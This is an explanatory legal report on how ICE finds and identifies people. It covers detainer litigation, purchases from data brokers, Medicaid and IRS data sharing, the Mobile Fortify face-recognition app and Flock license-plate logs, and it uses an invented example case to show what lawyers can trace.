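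The appeal did not settle what error rate is too high. Probable cause does not require a better-than-even chance of being right, so the government could argue that a system with a 6 percent error rate easily meets the standard. But at that rate, 50,000 detainers a year would include about 3,000 mistaken ones. The Ninth Circuit asked whether ICE "routinely" issues detainers without reasonably trustworthy evidence, and a judge could find 3,000 mistakes a year routine even though each detainer was probably correct. These figures do not measure the accuracy of CLEAR or Accurint, but a court could test a broker's data in the same way if ICE recorded how often the data led to the wrong person.

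The two sides settled before Birotte reconsidered the question. Their *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) covers detainers that ICE issues from the Los Angeles area or through the Laguna Niguel center based on database checks or a person's own statements. The officer must list every source he relied on, name each database and include the results, along with any search results he did not use. A reviewer at DHS headquarters, independent of ICE, must then agree that there is probable cause, in most cases within 48 hours, or ICE must cancel the detainer. In some risky situations, such as when databases conflict on whether the person is a citizen, ICE must first interview him or review his full immigration file.

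ICE must store these packages until the agreement expires in 2030, and every six months it must send the plaintiffs' lawyers a spreadsheet showing the time of each step. If ICE finds new evidence after an arrest and uses it to overcome a reviewer's objection, the officer must record on the I-213 what the evidence is and how ICE got it. These records come much closer to making the decision traceable than anything the Woodburn officers are known to have produced.

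But the agreement does not require ICE to appoint reviewers if it issues no detainers of these types. The agreement took effect on March 4, 2025, and the offices it covers can now only ask a jail for notice of a release date, according to the National Immigrant Justice Center, whose lawyers represented the class. In ILRC's *Gonzalez v. ICE Litigation Against ICE Detainers* (2025), the center's lawyers told defense attorneys that every detainer of these types from the Los Angeles area since that date was a violation. The agreement also does not cover arrests on the street, where officers can act on a purchased address without involving a jail.

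### Can the government buy what it would need a warrant to demand?

Phone location data raises an earlier question, whether the government may obtain the records at all. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police ordered a phone company to hand over a week of records showing which cell sites Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, which generally requires a warrant. An agency that buys similar data from a broker doesn't have to order anyone to produce it. In *Surveillance for Sale*, Resch reports that Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology compared such purchases to police paying a landlord $100 for a spare key because they have no warrant.

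The government responds that it buys what others may buy. Penlink says its tools use only public or commercially available data. Older cases give this argument some support. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the Supreme Court let police look into a fenced backyard from an airplane without a warrant because anyone flying over could have done the same. But in *Carpenter*, the Court reasoned that people do not expect anyone to record all their movements, even on public streets where others can see them. Even if a broker sells such a record, the people in it may not have expected the government to have it.

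The Supreme Court ruled on location records again on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a 2019 credit union robbery in Virginia had obtained a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to identify phones within 150 meters of the building around the time of the crime. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users and, after two rounds of narrowing, the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that obtaining the data was a search, even though it covered only a short period and came from a third party. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

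Both sides of the broker dispute can use Kagan's opinion. She wrote that police intrude on a person's privacy "when they demand the information", and a purchase involves no demand. But she also rejected the idea that people who use ordinary phone services share private information that companies can freely pass to the government. Her reasoning depended on how much the records reveal and whether users meant to share them, and neither changes when an agency buys the records. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, in its advisory *Chatrie v. United States*, suggests only that the decision "could" help limit access through brokers. That caution seems right, since the Court did not decide a case about purchased data.

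Congress could settle the matter by statute. In April 2024, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred agencies from buying Americans' data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but it did not become law in that Congress.

None of this helps much with an address from a utility bill or credit header. In *Carpenter*, the Court distinguished location records from phone numbers and bank records, which have long had little constitutional protection once a company holds them. Aguilar's lawyer would probably do better to challenge the accuracy of a purchased address than the purchase itself.

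### How the seller disappears from the case file

To challenge the address, the lawyer first has to learn that ICE bought it. The broker may hold the supplier and date of each entry, the match that linked the address to Aguilar's file, and a log of the ICE account that searched for him. ICE may have kept only the address. Under the federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act, a company that resells motor vehicle records must keep a list of recipients and their permitted purposes for five years and show it to the state motor vehicle department on request. Aguilar has no such right to see the list.

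In a federal lawsuit, his lawyer could subpoena the broker even though it is not a party. In a habeas case, the lawyer would usually first need the judge's permission to seek evidence. The broker could object that the request was too broad or would expose trade secrets, so a request for one person's entries and searches on one date has a better chance than a demand for the whole matching system.

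The Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies, so a request under it may produce ICE's contracts and any reports a broker delivered, but generally not the broker's own files on its suppliers. State public-records laws can reveal what data local agencies agree to give brokers. Feet in 2 Worlds obtained, through a records request, a LexisNexis addendum in which Portland's police bureau agreed to submit "Customer Data Contributions". A police spokesman denied that the contract required the bureau to share license plate or jail release data with LexisNexis.

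ICE is best placed to demand these records because it can set terms before it pays. It could require a broker to attach the original source and date to each address, keep search logs for a fixed period, and hand them over when a court asks. Without such terms, the logs might be gone by the time a lawyer knows to ask for them.

The source of an address can also be lost without anyone lying. ELITE might label Aguilar's address "CLEAR" and leave out the electric company that first recorded it. An officer exports a list of targets, and his team watches the building. The I-213 then states, truthfully, that officers saw Aguilar leave an apartment and get into a truck, but the form omits the reason they were watching the apartment. Some records in the *Gonzalez* trial were nearly as vague. ICE narratives explained mistaken detainers with the phrase "Upon review of database information", without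 naming the database.

Officers sometimes deliberately hide how they got evidence by finding a second, seemingly independent route to it, a practice called parallel construction. An officer who knows from a purchased record which truck to follow might wait until he sees a broken taillight, then report only the taillight. Under Supreme Court precedent, a real traffic violation generally justifies a stop whatever the officer's motive, so the stop could survive a challenge while the purchased record stayed hidden. To uncover the record, the driver's lawyer would have to ask the officer under oath why he was following the truck before he saw the taillight.

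## Medicaid and tax records passed to ICE

Government agencies often have a newer address for someone than any data broker does. Families have to report moves to keep their Medicaid coverage, and many unauthorized immigrants file tax returns with a number the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues to people who cannot get a Social Security number. In 2025, ICE began obtaining addresses from Medicaid and the IRS. States and advocacy groups sued, and the court filings show in unusual detail how ICE handled another agency's records.

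### The first Medicaid transfers

Medicaid pays for health care for people with low incomes. States run the program and send enrollee records to the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). CMS had long told patients that it used their information only to run health programs. Since at least 2013, ICE's published policy had been not to use Medicaid data for immigration enforcement.

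On June 10, 2025, HHS officials instructed CMS to hand over enrollee data, according to a timeline by the Economic Policy Institute. On July 9, CMS and ICE signed an agreement that gave ICE direct access to databases covering more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. News4JAX reported in *Judge orders RFK Jr.'s health department to stop sharing Medicaid data* (2025) that the government did not announce the agreement.

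A group of Democratic-led states sued on July 1, and on August 12 Judge Vince Chhabria barred DHS from using those states' Medicaid data for immigration enforcement, including data it already had. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), he saw nothing "categorically unlawful" about DHS getting data from other agencies. He objected that the agencies had dropped a policy that patients and clinics relied on, apparently without weighing the consequences. They had not considered giving ICE only the addresses of people in the country illegally, instead of every patient's medical information. Chhabria left them free to try again with a proper explanation.

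### The government's legal case for sharing

The agencies returned in November with a memo from ICE and a notice from CMS. They rely mainly on section 1360(b) of title 8, under which information in any federal agency's records about the identity and location of noncitizens "shall be made available" to DHS on request. Another statute gives the DHS secretary access to information that other agencies hold. ICE added that noncitizens generally have to give DHS their addresses anyway, so people in the country illegally have little claim to withhold them.

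The states replied that DHS's right to request information does not permit CMS to share it. They also cited the Privacy Act, the medical privacy law HIPAA and the Social Security Act. In a December 29 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, with the same title as the August one, Chhabria rejected these arguments as they applied to basic information. He reasoned that DHS's entitlement would be meaningless if other agencies could refuse its requests, and that the privacy laws allow disclosures for law enforcement or where another federal law provides for them.

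The government's case is strong for addresses and much weaker for anything else. Section 1360(b) covers the identity and location of noncitizens, so it does not cover citizens' records or anyone's diagnosis. Chhabria therefore let CMS share only six items from the 22 plaintiff states: citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. CMS could share them only for noncitizens "not lawfully residing in the United States," and only if it could separate their information from that of citizens and permanent residents.

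In the invented case, Tomás Aguilar's address is in the Medicaid files because he put it on forms for his daughter, a U.S. citizen. If the family lives in one of the 22 states, CMS probably cannot give ICE that entry under this condition, because his address is also hers.

### What ICE received in 2026

Sharing could resume on January 5, 2026, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Two days later, CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some in the country legally, according to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included U.S. citizens.

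CMS may have had no reliable way to follow the order. *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026) quotes the health policy group KFF as saying that if CMS's data resembles what researchers can see, "it is not possible to isolate immigrants who are not lawfully present." The government's lawyers eventually explained that CMS had sent data on people its database listed as noncitizens. That group includes permanent residents and refugees, so the filter could not have satisfied the order.

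The states spent more than two months trying to learn this. Their emails with the government's lawyers appear in the California Attorney General's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026):

- On February 6, the government wrote that having a green card or visa was "not completely determinative" of whether someone was legally present.
- On February 20, it wrote that ICE was still working out the "edge cases" in a large and complex data set. ICE had not loaded the data into any system officers use, or used it in operations.
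- On March 13, it wrote that the data was still outside ICE's enforcement databases, and proposed to filter it down to people with final removal orders.
- Shortly before the states filed their motion on March 26, it offered to delete what CMS had sent since the December order.

The states replied that if ICE needed to filter the file, the file must contain people whose data ICE should not have. *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (Adlin, 2026) reports that at a hearing on April 30, the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' data until Chhabria clarified his order. Chhabria warned that if the government could not be careful enough with the information, it could not use it. In late May, after officials admitted that the January transfers had gone too far, he paused the sharing.

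In July, the Justice Department disclosed that CMS had accidentally sent ICE the same file again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. Alberto Briseno, a section chief at Homeland Security Investigations, declared that ICE had deleted the new copy without using it for enforcement. A day later, ICE searched more broadly and found that half a dozen users still had the January file. Briseno said he knew of no other copies, but that it was difficult to promise ICE had found "every possible variation of the file."

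The states then revealed, in a motion on July 16, that ICE had also sent the data to Palantir in a Microsoft Teams chat. When the states asked how officials knew that Palantir and other contractors had purged the data, the government answered that it had deleted the data from the chat. It also produced a redacted transcript in which ICE personnel appear to ask Palantir to delete the file. Palantir told NPR that it had purged the dataset on the government's instructions. NPR's reporting does not make clear when Palantir received the file or whether anyone loaded it into ELITE. The assurances in February and March concerned ICE's own systems, so they could have been accurate while a contractor held a copy.

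The government asked Chhabria to widen the order to potentially every immigrant without permanent status. On September 3, he ruled that ICE may not have the Medicaid data of people with valid, unexpired visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He doubted that ICE should have data on people with Temporary Protected Status or under Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which protects some people who came to the country as children. "They are here lawfully," he said. He told the two sides to agree on the order's scope, though he was unsure how it should apply to DACA recipients, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*.

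His order protects only the 22 states' data. In April 2026, the National Health Law Program (2026) filed its own complaint, alleging that HHS and CMS had still not fully disclosed what they give ICE. In another case, a New York judge refused to block an HHS plan to share aid recipients' information with other agencies, including DHS. The nonprofits challenging the plan had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

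### Why merged records are hard to delete

ICE had trouble finding copies of a single file, and copies are harder to find once someone has merged the file with other records. Suppose CMS wrongly sends ICE the record of Aguilar's daughter, and software combines the address on it with one from a data broker. The scores in this example are also invented.

| Record | Address | Source | Latest date | Confidence score |
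|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's file, before merging | 418 Alder Street, Apt. 3 | Electric company | March 2024 | 71 |
| Medicaid file, before merging | 418 Alder Street, Apt. 3 | Daughter's enrollment, CMS transfer of January 7, 2026 | November 2025 | None yet |
| Merged, sources dropped | 418 Alder Street, Apt. 3 | Blank | November 2025 | 94 |
| Merged, sources kept | 418 Alder Street, Apt. 3 | Electric company (March 2024); CMS transfer (November 2025) | November 2025 | 94 |

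A judge now orders ICE to delete the Medicaid data, and an employee deletes the CMS file. If the software discarded the sources when it merged the data, the merged record doesn't change. ICE can lawfully keep the address, because the electric company supplied it too, but the record still contains the November 2025 date and 23 of the 94 points, which came from Medicaid. An officer who chooses Aguilar's building because of the high score is still using Medicaid data, with no way to know it. If the software kept the sources, an engineer can remove the CMS entry and recalculate the score, which returns to 71.

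ICE could instead rebuild the merged database from the original files without the Medicaid one, but only if it had kept those files and a list of which ones went in. Neither method changes a target list that someone has already exported. Tim Cushing of Techdirt, in *ICE Illegally Scooped Up Medicaid Data, Then Shared It With Palantir* (2026), made a similar point about Palantir's purge, that deleting the source files doesn't by itself remove the data from a company's databases. If Palantir never merged the Medicaid file, deleting every copy would be enough, and an import log could show that it was never merged.

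The source label also has to be specific enough for ICE to apply Chhabria's order, which covers only Medicaid data from certain states. ICE would need to know the program, the state and the date of the transfer. "HHS," one of the sources in ELITE, would not be enough, because the department runs other programs that hold immigrants' addresses, including the one that places unaccompanied children with sponsors.

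Oregon is one of those states, and the August 2025 injunction was in force when officers went to Woodburn that October. If an Oregon Medicaid address had helped lead them there, DHS would have violated a federal court order. No public evidence shows that this happened, and a label reading only "HHS" would not be enough to tell whether it did.

### How the IRS counted its disclosures

The IRS and DHS signed a memorandum on sharing data in April 2025. That summer, according to FedScoop, ICE sent the IRS a file with the names, addresses and final removal order information of 1.28 million people, and the IRS used a script to compare it with tax records. The IRS returned last known addresses for 47,289 people, about 3.7 percent of those listed. This was more careful than CMS's approach, because the IRS did the matching itself and returned only the matches, while CMS sent ICE the records of millions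 of people and left ICE to work out which ones it could use.

Section 6103 of the tax code makes tax information confidential, with exceptions. The exception at issue covers certain criminal investigations unrelated to tax and requires the requesting agency to give the taxpayer's name and address. ICE therefore had to supply an address for each person whose address it wanted. This makes it harder to use tax files simply to find people, and gives the IRS something to check before it releases an address.

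When ICE's entry included a Social Security number, the IRS script matched on that number without confirming that ICE had supplied an address. The IRS released 42,695 addresses this way. It compared names and addresses only when an entry had no number, and released the other 4,594 addresses on that basis, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Judge Says IRS 'Violated the IRC Approximately 42,695 Times'*.

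In February 2026, the IRS admitted in court that it had answered some incomplete requests, which TaxProf Blog's *ICE and the IRS* (2026) described as a "small but material percentage" of the total. Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., arrived at a much larger number. On February 26, she ruled that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, once for each address it released without making the check, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules IRS violated federal law* (2026). That figure does not count misidentified people, and most of the addresses may well have belonged to the right person, because a taxpayer number is usually a better identifier than a name.

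She could be so exact because the IRS still knew what ICE had asked for, what it had released and how it had made each match. Section 6103(p)(3) requires the IRS to keep permanent, standardized records of requests for tax information and its disclosures, and the exceptions don't cover this kind of request. The rule doesn't prevent improper disclosures, but it makes them much easier to count. In the Medicaid case, the states were still asking in March whose records CMS had sent in January.

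Kollar-Kotelly blocked the data-sharing arrangement in November 2025. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld that decision on September 8, 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). The panel found that the challengers had standing and that the arrangement was likely illegal (Law360, *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*).

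The government did better in a separate D.C. Circuit case, where the judges held that addresses are not "taxpayer return information," which gets extra protection, according to The Daily Signal's *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing*. The rulings seem compatible. The IRS may be able to give ICE an address in response to a proper request, but it still has to check that the request is proper.

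### Does the Computer Matching Act apply?

Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act in 1988, as agencies increasingly compared computer files to find people receiving benefits improperly. Before a covered "matching program" begins, the agencies must sign an agreement that states its purpose and legal authority, describes the records and data fields they will compare, sets rules for destroying the results, and restricts copying and passing on the records. An agency must also publish notice of the program at least 30 days in advance. Before taking adverse action against someone because of a match, an agency generally must verify the information independently, tell the person what it found and allow time to contest it.

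These rules would have helped with several of the problems in the Medicaid case. The states would have learned from such an agreement which fields CMS was sending, and the agreement's limits on sharing records further would have applied to the Teams chat with Palantir.

But the act defines a matching program mainly by its purpose. The comparison must be meant to check eligibility for federal benefits or compliance with their rules, or to recover money owed under a benefit program. (The act also covers comparisons of federal payroll and personnel files.) The government can argue that ICE had a different purpose, finding people to deport. The act also exempts some matches by agencies that mainly enforce criminal law, if they have already opened an investigation of named people. ICE might invoke this exemption for the list it sent the IRS, though much of its work is civil. The exemption would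 be a poor fit for a file on millions of Medicaid patients.

The argument for treating the Medicaid transfers as a matching program is that eligibility depends partly on immigration status, so comparing Medicaid records with immigration files can also reveal who should not be receiving benefits. If HHS used the results for that, the comparison would probably be a matching program, whatever ICE did with the addresses. If HHS did not, the government has the better reading of the text. Chhabria's 2025 orders did not address the question.

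In August 2026, DHS also told U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services to compile lists of people suspected of voting illegally, using sources that included state and local governments, so that agents could question them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2026) blocked the program in October. Voting is not a federal benefit, so a comparison made only to find illegal voters also seems to fall outside the act's definition.

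Even if a court applied the act to the Medicaid transfers, it would protect only citizens and permanent residents. Aguilar's daughter would be entitled to notice before a mistaken match ended her health coverage, but the act would not require officers to notify her father before using the address on her forms to find him.

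## Face recognition in the field: Mobile Fortify and police cases

Officers with the right address may still not know who has just left the building. ICE and CBP officers use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a face with photographs in government databases, to identify people on the spot. In Woodburn, an officer tried it on M-J-M-A- after the team pulled her from the van. A wrong face match can be harder to notice than an outdated address because the stranger selected by the software looks like the person in front of the officer.

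### How a face search works

The photograph an officer submits is called the probe image. Software finds the face in it and converts the face into a template, a list of numbers designed so that two photos of the same person give similar lists. Face unlock on a phone makes a one-to-one comparison between a new template and a stored one. Mobile Fortify runs a one-to-many search, which compares the probe's template with every template in a database, scores each pair for similarity and ranks the results.

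The agency or its contractor also sets a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a possible match. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong names but misses more people who are in the database. Some systems show a single result and others a list. In 2016, a search of the FBI's face database returned 2 to 50 candidates, according to *Face Recognition Technology* (2016), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

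None of these steps establishes that the person is in the database. If he is missing, some stranger still gets the highest score, and the officer sees a match if that score clears the threshold. A larger database makes such a false match more likely. Mobile Fortify searches about 200 million images, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. Suppose photos of two different people have a one in 10 billion chance of clearing the threshold. (This number is invented, like the others in this example.) A search of 200 million strangers' photos would produce a false match about 2 percent of the time.

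The damage from that 2 percent depends on whom officers scan. Suppose they scan 1,000 people in each of two places. The software correctly identifies 90 percent of the people in the database and shows nothing for the other 10 percent.

| | Border crossing | City street |
|---|---|---|
| People in the database | 500 | 50 |
| Correct matches | 450 | 45 |
| False matches among everyone else | 10 | 19 |
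| Share of matches with the wrong name | 2% | 30% |

The software is equally good at the airport and on the street, but almost a third of the street matches are wrong. Accuracy measured at an airport is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in a parking lot, where bad light, odd angles and hats can make matches even less reliable. Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that ICE uses the technology in the conditions that produce the highest false match rates, according to Truthout's *Newly Released Footage Highlights ICE’s Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. Error rates have also been higher for women and people of color.

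Even a correct match does not show that someone is removable. The databases include photos from TSA PreCheck, an airport screening program that many citizens join, according to an advisory from Just Futures Law (2026).

### What DHS keeps after a scan

Mobile Fortify first sends the photo to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. If that search finds no match, the officer can use the phone's camera to capture fingerprints and compare them with the government's largest biometric database. CBP built the traveler service to check people entering and leaving the country. At an airport, it can compare a passenger with the people expected on a flight, which is much easier than finding a stranger among millions. When the app finds a match, it returns biographical details and shows whether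 the person has a removal order.

Illinois and Chicago alleged in their January complaint, *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026), that DHS had used the app more than 100,000 times since launching it around June 2025. That would be over 400 times a day. The figure counts scans instead of people, so M-J-M-A- would count twice, and it doesn't show how many scans returned a match or how many matches were wrong. The total has presumably grown, because *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes agents using the app throughout a large operation in Minnesota in 2026.

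404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports, based on an internal DHS document, that people cannot decline a scan and that DHS stores the photos, including those of citizens, for 15 years. CBP keeps them in its Automated Targeting System, which feeds DHS watchlists. Stanley, writing for the ACLU, quotes the department's plan to retain "all photographs, including the non-match photographs."

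That is a serious intrusion on people whom officers had no reason to suspect. It also means the photo from a disputed scan should still exist when a lawyer asks for it. But the photo would not show which names and scores came back, so the lawyer would also need to know whether CBP kept those. Tomás Aguilar could not use the Privacy Act to get the records of his scan. His daughter could try to get hers, although agencies can exempt some law enforcement files.

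Shortly before the launch, DHS dropped its main internal rules on face recognition, a 2023 directive that required bias testing and oversight by the department's privacy and civil rights offices. The directive was rescinded by February 14, 2025, according to the Illinois complaint, which Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* summarizes. It let citizens opt out only of uses outside law enforcement, so it probably would not have helped anyone refuse a scan on the street. The testing requirement might have mattered more, because it could have produced error rates for lawyers to cite.

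An initial DHS analysis concluded that Mobile Fortify required a privacy impact assessment. By November 2025, ICE had not completed one specifically for the app, according to the *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025) from EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. ICE instead pointed to a 2019 assessment of one of its enforcement databases, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*.

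### Two scans of one woman in Oregon

The first search for M-J-M-A- returned a woman named Maria, whom the officer called a "very similar person." The officer testified that she was not sure whether Maria was the woman in custody. A second search returned someone else. Both names were wrong, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, which draws on a CBP official's testimony. Because the results differed, the officers could have seen that at least one was wrong even without knowing M-J-M-A-'s real name.

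ICE has told lawmakers that the app provides a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. A birth certificate has no photograph, so it cannot prove that the person carrying it is the person named on it, but a face match also cannot prove that the file on the screen belongs to the person scanned. Judge Kasubhai noted that nothing short of fingerprinting would make the officers certain of M-J-M-A-'s identity. Even fingerprints wouldn't settle her immigration status, because the records they lead to can be as unreliable as those in the *Gonzalez* trial.

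If officers had treated the first result as definitive, M-J-M-A- might have entered detention under Maria's name and immigration history. Her lawyers would then have had to prove that the file belonged to another woman, and relatives searching for her by her own name might not have found her.

The failed searches seem to have made little difference. Body-camera footage shows an officer saying, "She doesn't want to identify herself, we'll just take her," and ICE took her to Tacoma without a reliable identification. After detaining another worker, an officer said that "Mobile Fortify couldn't find him." A blank result is weak evidence of immigration status, because the man could have crossed the border without ever meeting an official, or he could be a citizen who has never had a passport.

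The public knows about these searches because officers testified and the lawyers obtained video. Without that evidence, M-J-M-A-'s lawyers might have known only that someone had pointed a phone at her.

### The lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago

Illinois and Chicago described several scans of citizens. Jesus Gutierrez was walking home from the gym in Chicago when two agents stopped him. He said he was a citizen but had no identification, so they handcuffed him, put him in their car and scanned his face. They then believed him. In Aurora, Border Patrol agents stopped two teenagers riding bicycles near a high school. One, a 16-year-old, said he was a citizen but wasn't carrying his school ID. An agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?"

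The Gutierrez scan is a reasonable argument for the app, because agents might have held him longer without the scan. But he needed it only because agents had already detained him, and the app could not justify the stop afterward.

The state and city argued that DHS had no authority to scan people this way far from the border, and that doing so undermined the Illinois constitution's protection against invasions of privacy. On November 30, 2026, Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the whole suit, which also challenged warrantless arrests and the use of tear gas. Many agents had left Illinois before the suit began, and she found that the state and city lacked standing because any future misconduct was speculative, according to Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026). She did not decide whether the scans were legal.

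The plaintiffs have until February 1 to file again, and Ellis urged them to focus on policies that affect them directly and that agents are still enforcing. Storing the photos for 15 years is arguably such a policy, but Illinois would have to explain how the storage harms the state as well as its residents. Gutierrez could explain his own injury much more easily, but to get an order against future scans, he would probably have to show a real risk that agents would scan him again.

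### What criminal defendants have won

Police departments have used face searches for much longer, and criminal defendants have had more success learning about them. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), New Jersey detectives were investigating an armed store robbery. A state intelligence center found no match for an image from the security video, but New York City Police Department analysts found a possible match with Francisco Arteaga. Witnesses then picked his photo from lineups.

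Arteaga asked for the software's name and version, its source code and error rates, the original and edited probe images, the ranked candidates with their scores, and the analyst's report and qualifications. A trial judge refused, but the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court reversed, reasoning that the information was relevant to the reliability of the identification and could help Arteaga argue that someone else committed the robbery.

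The decision strongly undercuts the claim that a face match is "only a lead." Prosecutors could rely on witnesses at trial, but the witnesses were looking at Arteaga's photo because the software had returned him as a possible match. The source code is the easiest of his requests to object to, since it is commercially valuable and hard to interpret. The list of candidates would be easy to hand over and could immediately show how many other people resembled the robber.

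Robert Williams's case in Detroit shows why that list matters. A face recognition search using a still from a store's video produced a list on which his expired driver's license photo ranked ninth. Police then showed his photo in a lineup to a security contractor, who picked him out even though she had seen only the video, not the theft itself. In January 2020, police arrested Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours.

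A lineup like this adds little independent evidence. The software has already chosen someone who resembles the thief, so a witness is likely to see the resemblance too. An immigration officer who compares the photo on his phone with the person in front of him has the same problem.

In the June 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change its rules. Police may not arrest someone based only on a face search, or on a lineup that directly follows one without independent evidence. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The department must also train officers in the technology's risks and review cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain arrest warrants. This review can find mistakes that no defendant knew to raise, which *Arteaga* cannot do, but the settlement binds only Detroit's police department.

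Maryland went further with a statute that took effect in October 2024. Prosecutors there must tell defendants which systems police used, which databases they searched and which results led to further investigation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Illinois Biometric Surveillance Act*, a bill in the 2025–2026 legislative session, would let people sue and would bar the state office that issues driver's licenses from running most face searches. States have little power to regulate federal officers directly, so restricting access to state photos may be the bill's more effective part.

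These protections could soon matter in more immigration arrests. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) describes a DHS document under which potentially more than a thousand local agencies would get a second app to check immigration status. If a scan by a New Jersey officer led to a state criminal charge, the defendant could cite *Arteaga*, but someone who was only transferred to ICE would have no comparable right to discovery.

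### The facts needed to contest a match

Aguilar's lawyer would need five pieces of information to contest a face match. The probe image would show whether the photo was blurred or badly lit, and the threshold would show how much similarity the system required. The candidate list would show who else looked like Aguilar. An expert could use the software version to look for relevant test results. The lawyer would also need an account of the officer's decision, covering what he saw on the screen, what else he checked and what he did next.

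| Fact | Oregon scans | *Arteaga* | Williams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe image | Officer described taking it | Court ordered disclosure, including edited copies | Known: a still from store video |
| Threshold | Not reported | Court ordered disclosure of scores and their scale | Not reported |
| Candidate list | Two results described in testimony | Court ordered disclosure of the full ranked list | Williams's rank became known |
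| Software version | Only the app's name reported | Court ordered disclosure | Vendor publicly identified |
| Officer's decision | Testimony and video | Court ordered disclosure of the analyst's report | Became known through his lawsuit |

The court in *Arteaga* ordered the disclosure of far more information than anyone is known to have obtained about Mobile Fortify. M-J-M-A-'s lawyers got good evidence of what the officers decided, which was probably the most useful fact for challenging her arrest. They would have needed the other four facts if ICE had insisted that she was Maria. A lawyer should ask for all five soon after an arrest, but first ask whether anyone scanned the client's face, because the I-213 may not mention a scan.

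## License plate searches and what their logs showed

A license plate search can be much easier to trace than a face scan, because hundreds of police departments may each hold a record of it. The officers in Woodburn checked plates to learn who owned nearby vehicles. A network of plate-reading cameras can also show where a vehicle has been. Flock Safety of Atlanta runs the country's largest such network. In 2025, its search logs showed that local police were looking up vehicles for ICE, sometimes using cameras in states that forbid such searches.

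### From a passing truck to a log entry

Flock's cameras photograph every vehicle that passes. Software reads the plate and records features that police can search for, such as the vehicle's color, make or bumper stickers. An officer who has only part of a plate can still search for a white van with a roof rack. Flock kept the images and data for 30 days by default, according to The Daily Herald's *Judge denies request to exempt Flock footage from Public Records Act*.

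Each Flock customer controls its own cameras and can share access with no one, particular agencies, agencies in its state or within a certain distance, or police nationwide. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a University of Washington Center for Human Rights study of search logs in Washington state, reports that Flock had more than 80,000 cameras in 49 states by October 2025. Home Depot, Lowe's and other private customers also share images with police.

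Suppose that in May 2025 a Florida sheriff's deputy looked up Tomás Aguilar's truck as a favor to an ICE officer. The deputy searched for the plate over the past 30 days and entered "ICE" as the reason. Flock recorded the deputy's name and agency, the time, the plate, the period searched, the reason, and the number of networks and cameras searched. The log also had a field for a case number.

This entry would appear in the sheriff's log, which Flock calls an Organization Audit, and in the Network Audit of every police department whose cameras the deputy searched. A records clerk in a small Illinois city could therefore have a record of a search that a Florida deputy ran as a favor to ICE.

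But the log entry would not include the search results. Aguilar's lawyer could learn that the deputy had looked for the truck, but not that a camera had recorded it outside a roofing supplier at 6:40 most mornings.

### The logs from Danville and Washington state

Researchers who asked to remain anonymous obtained the Network Audit of the Danville, Illinois, police department through a public-records request and gave it to reporters. In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* described more than 4,000 searches that local and state police made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. The log covered June 1, 2024 to May 5, 2025, according to the magazine Reason.

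The reporters relied on what officers had typed in the reason field, including "immigration," "ICE WARRANT" and "ICE+ERO" (ERO is the ICE division that handles deportations). They also asked police departments to explain their searches. Some searches that mentioned ICE dated from the Biden administration, but every search with "immigration" listed as the reason came after Donald Trump's second inauguration.

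Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025) reported that since 2023 Illinois has barred sharing plate-reader data with police investigating undocumented immigrants. Reporters in Georgia then found five Atlanta-area police agencies in the same log, according to the Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock Safety’s license plate readers used for immigration enforcement* (2025).

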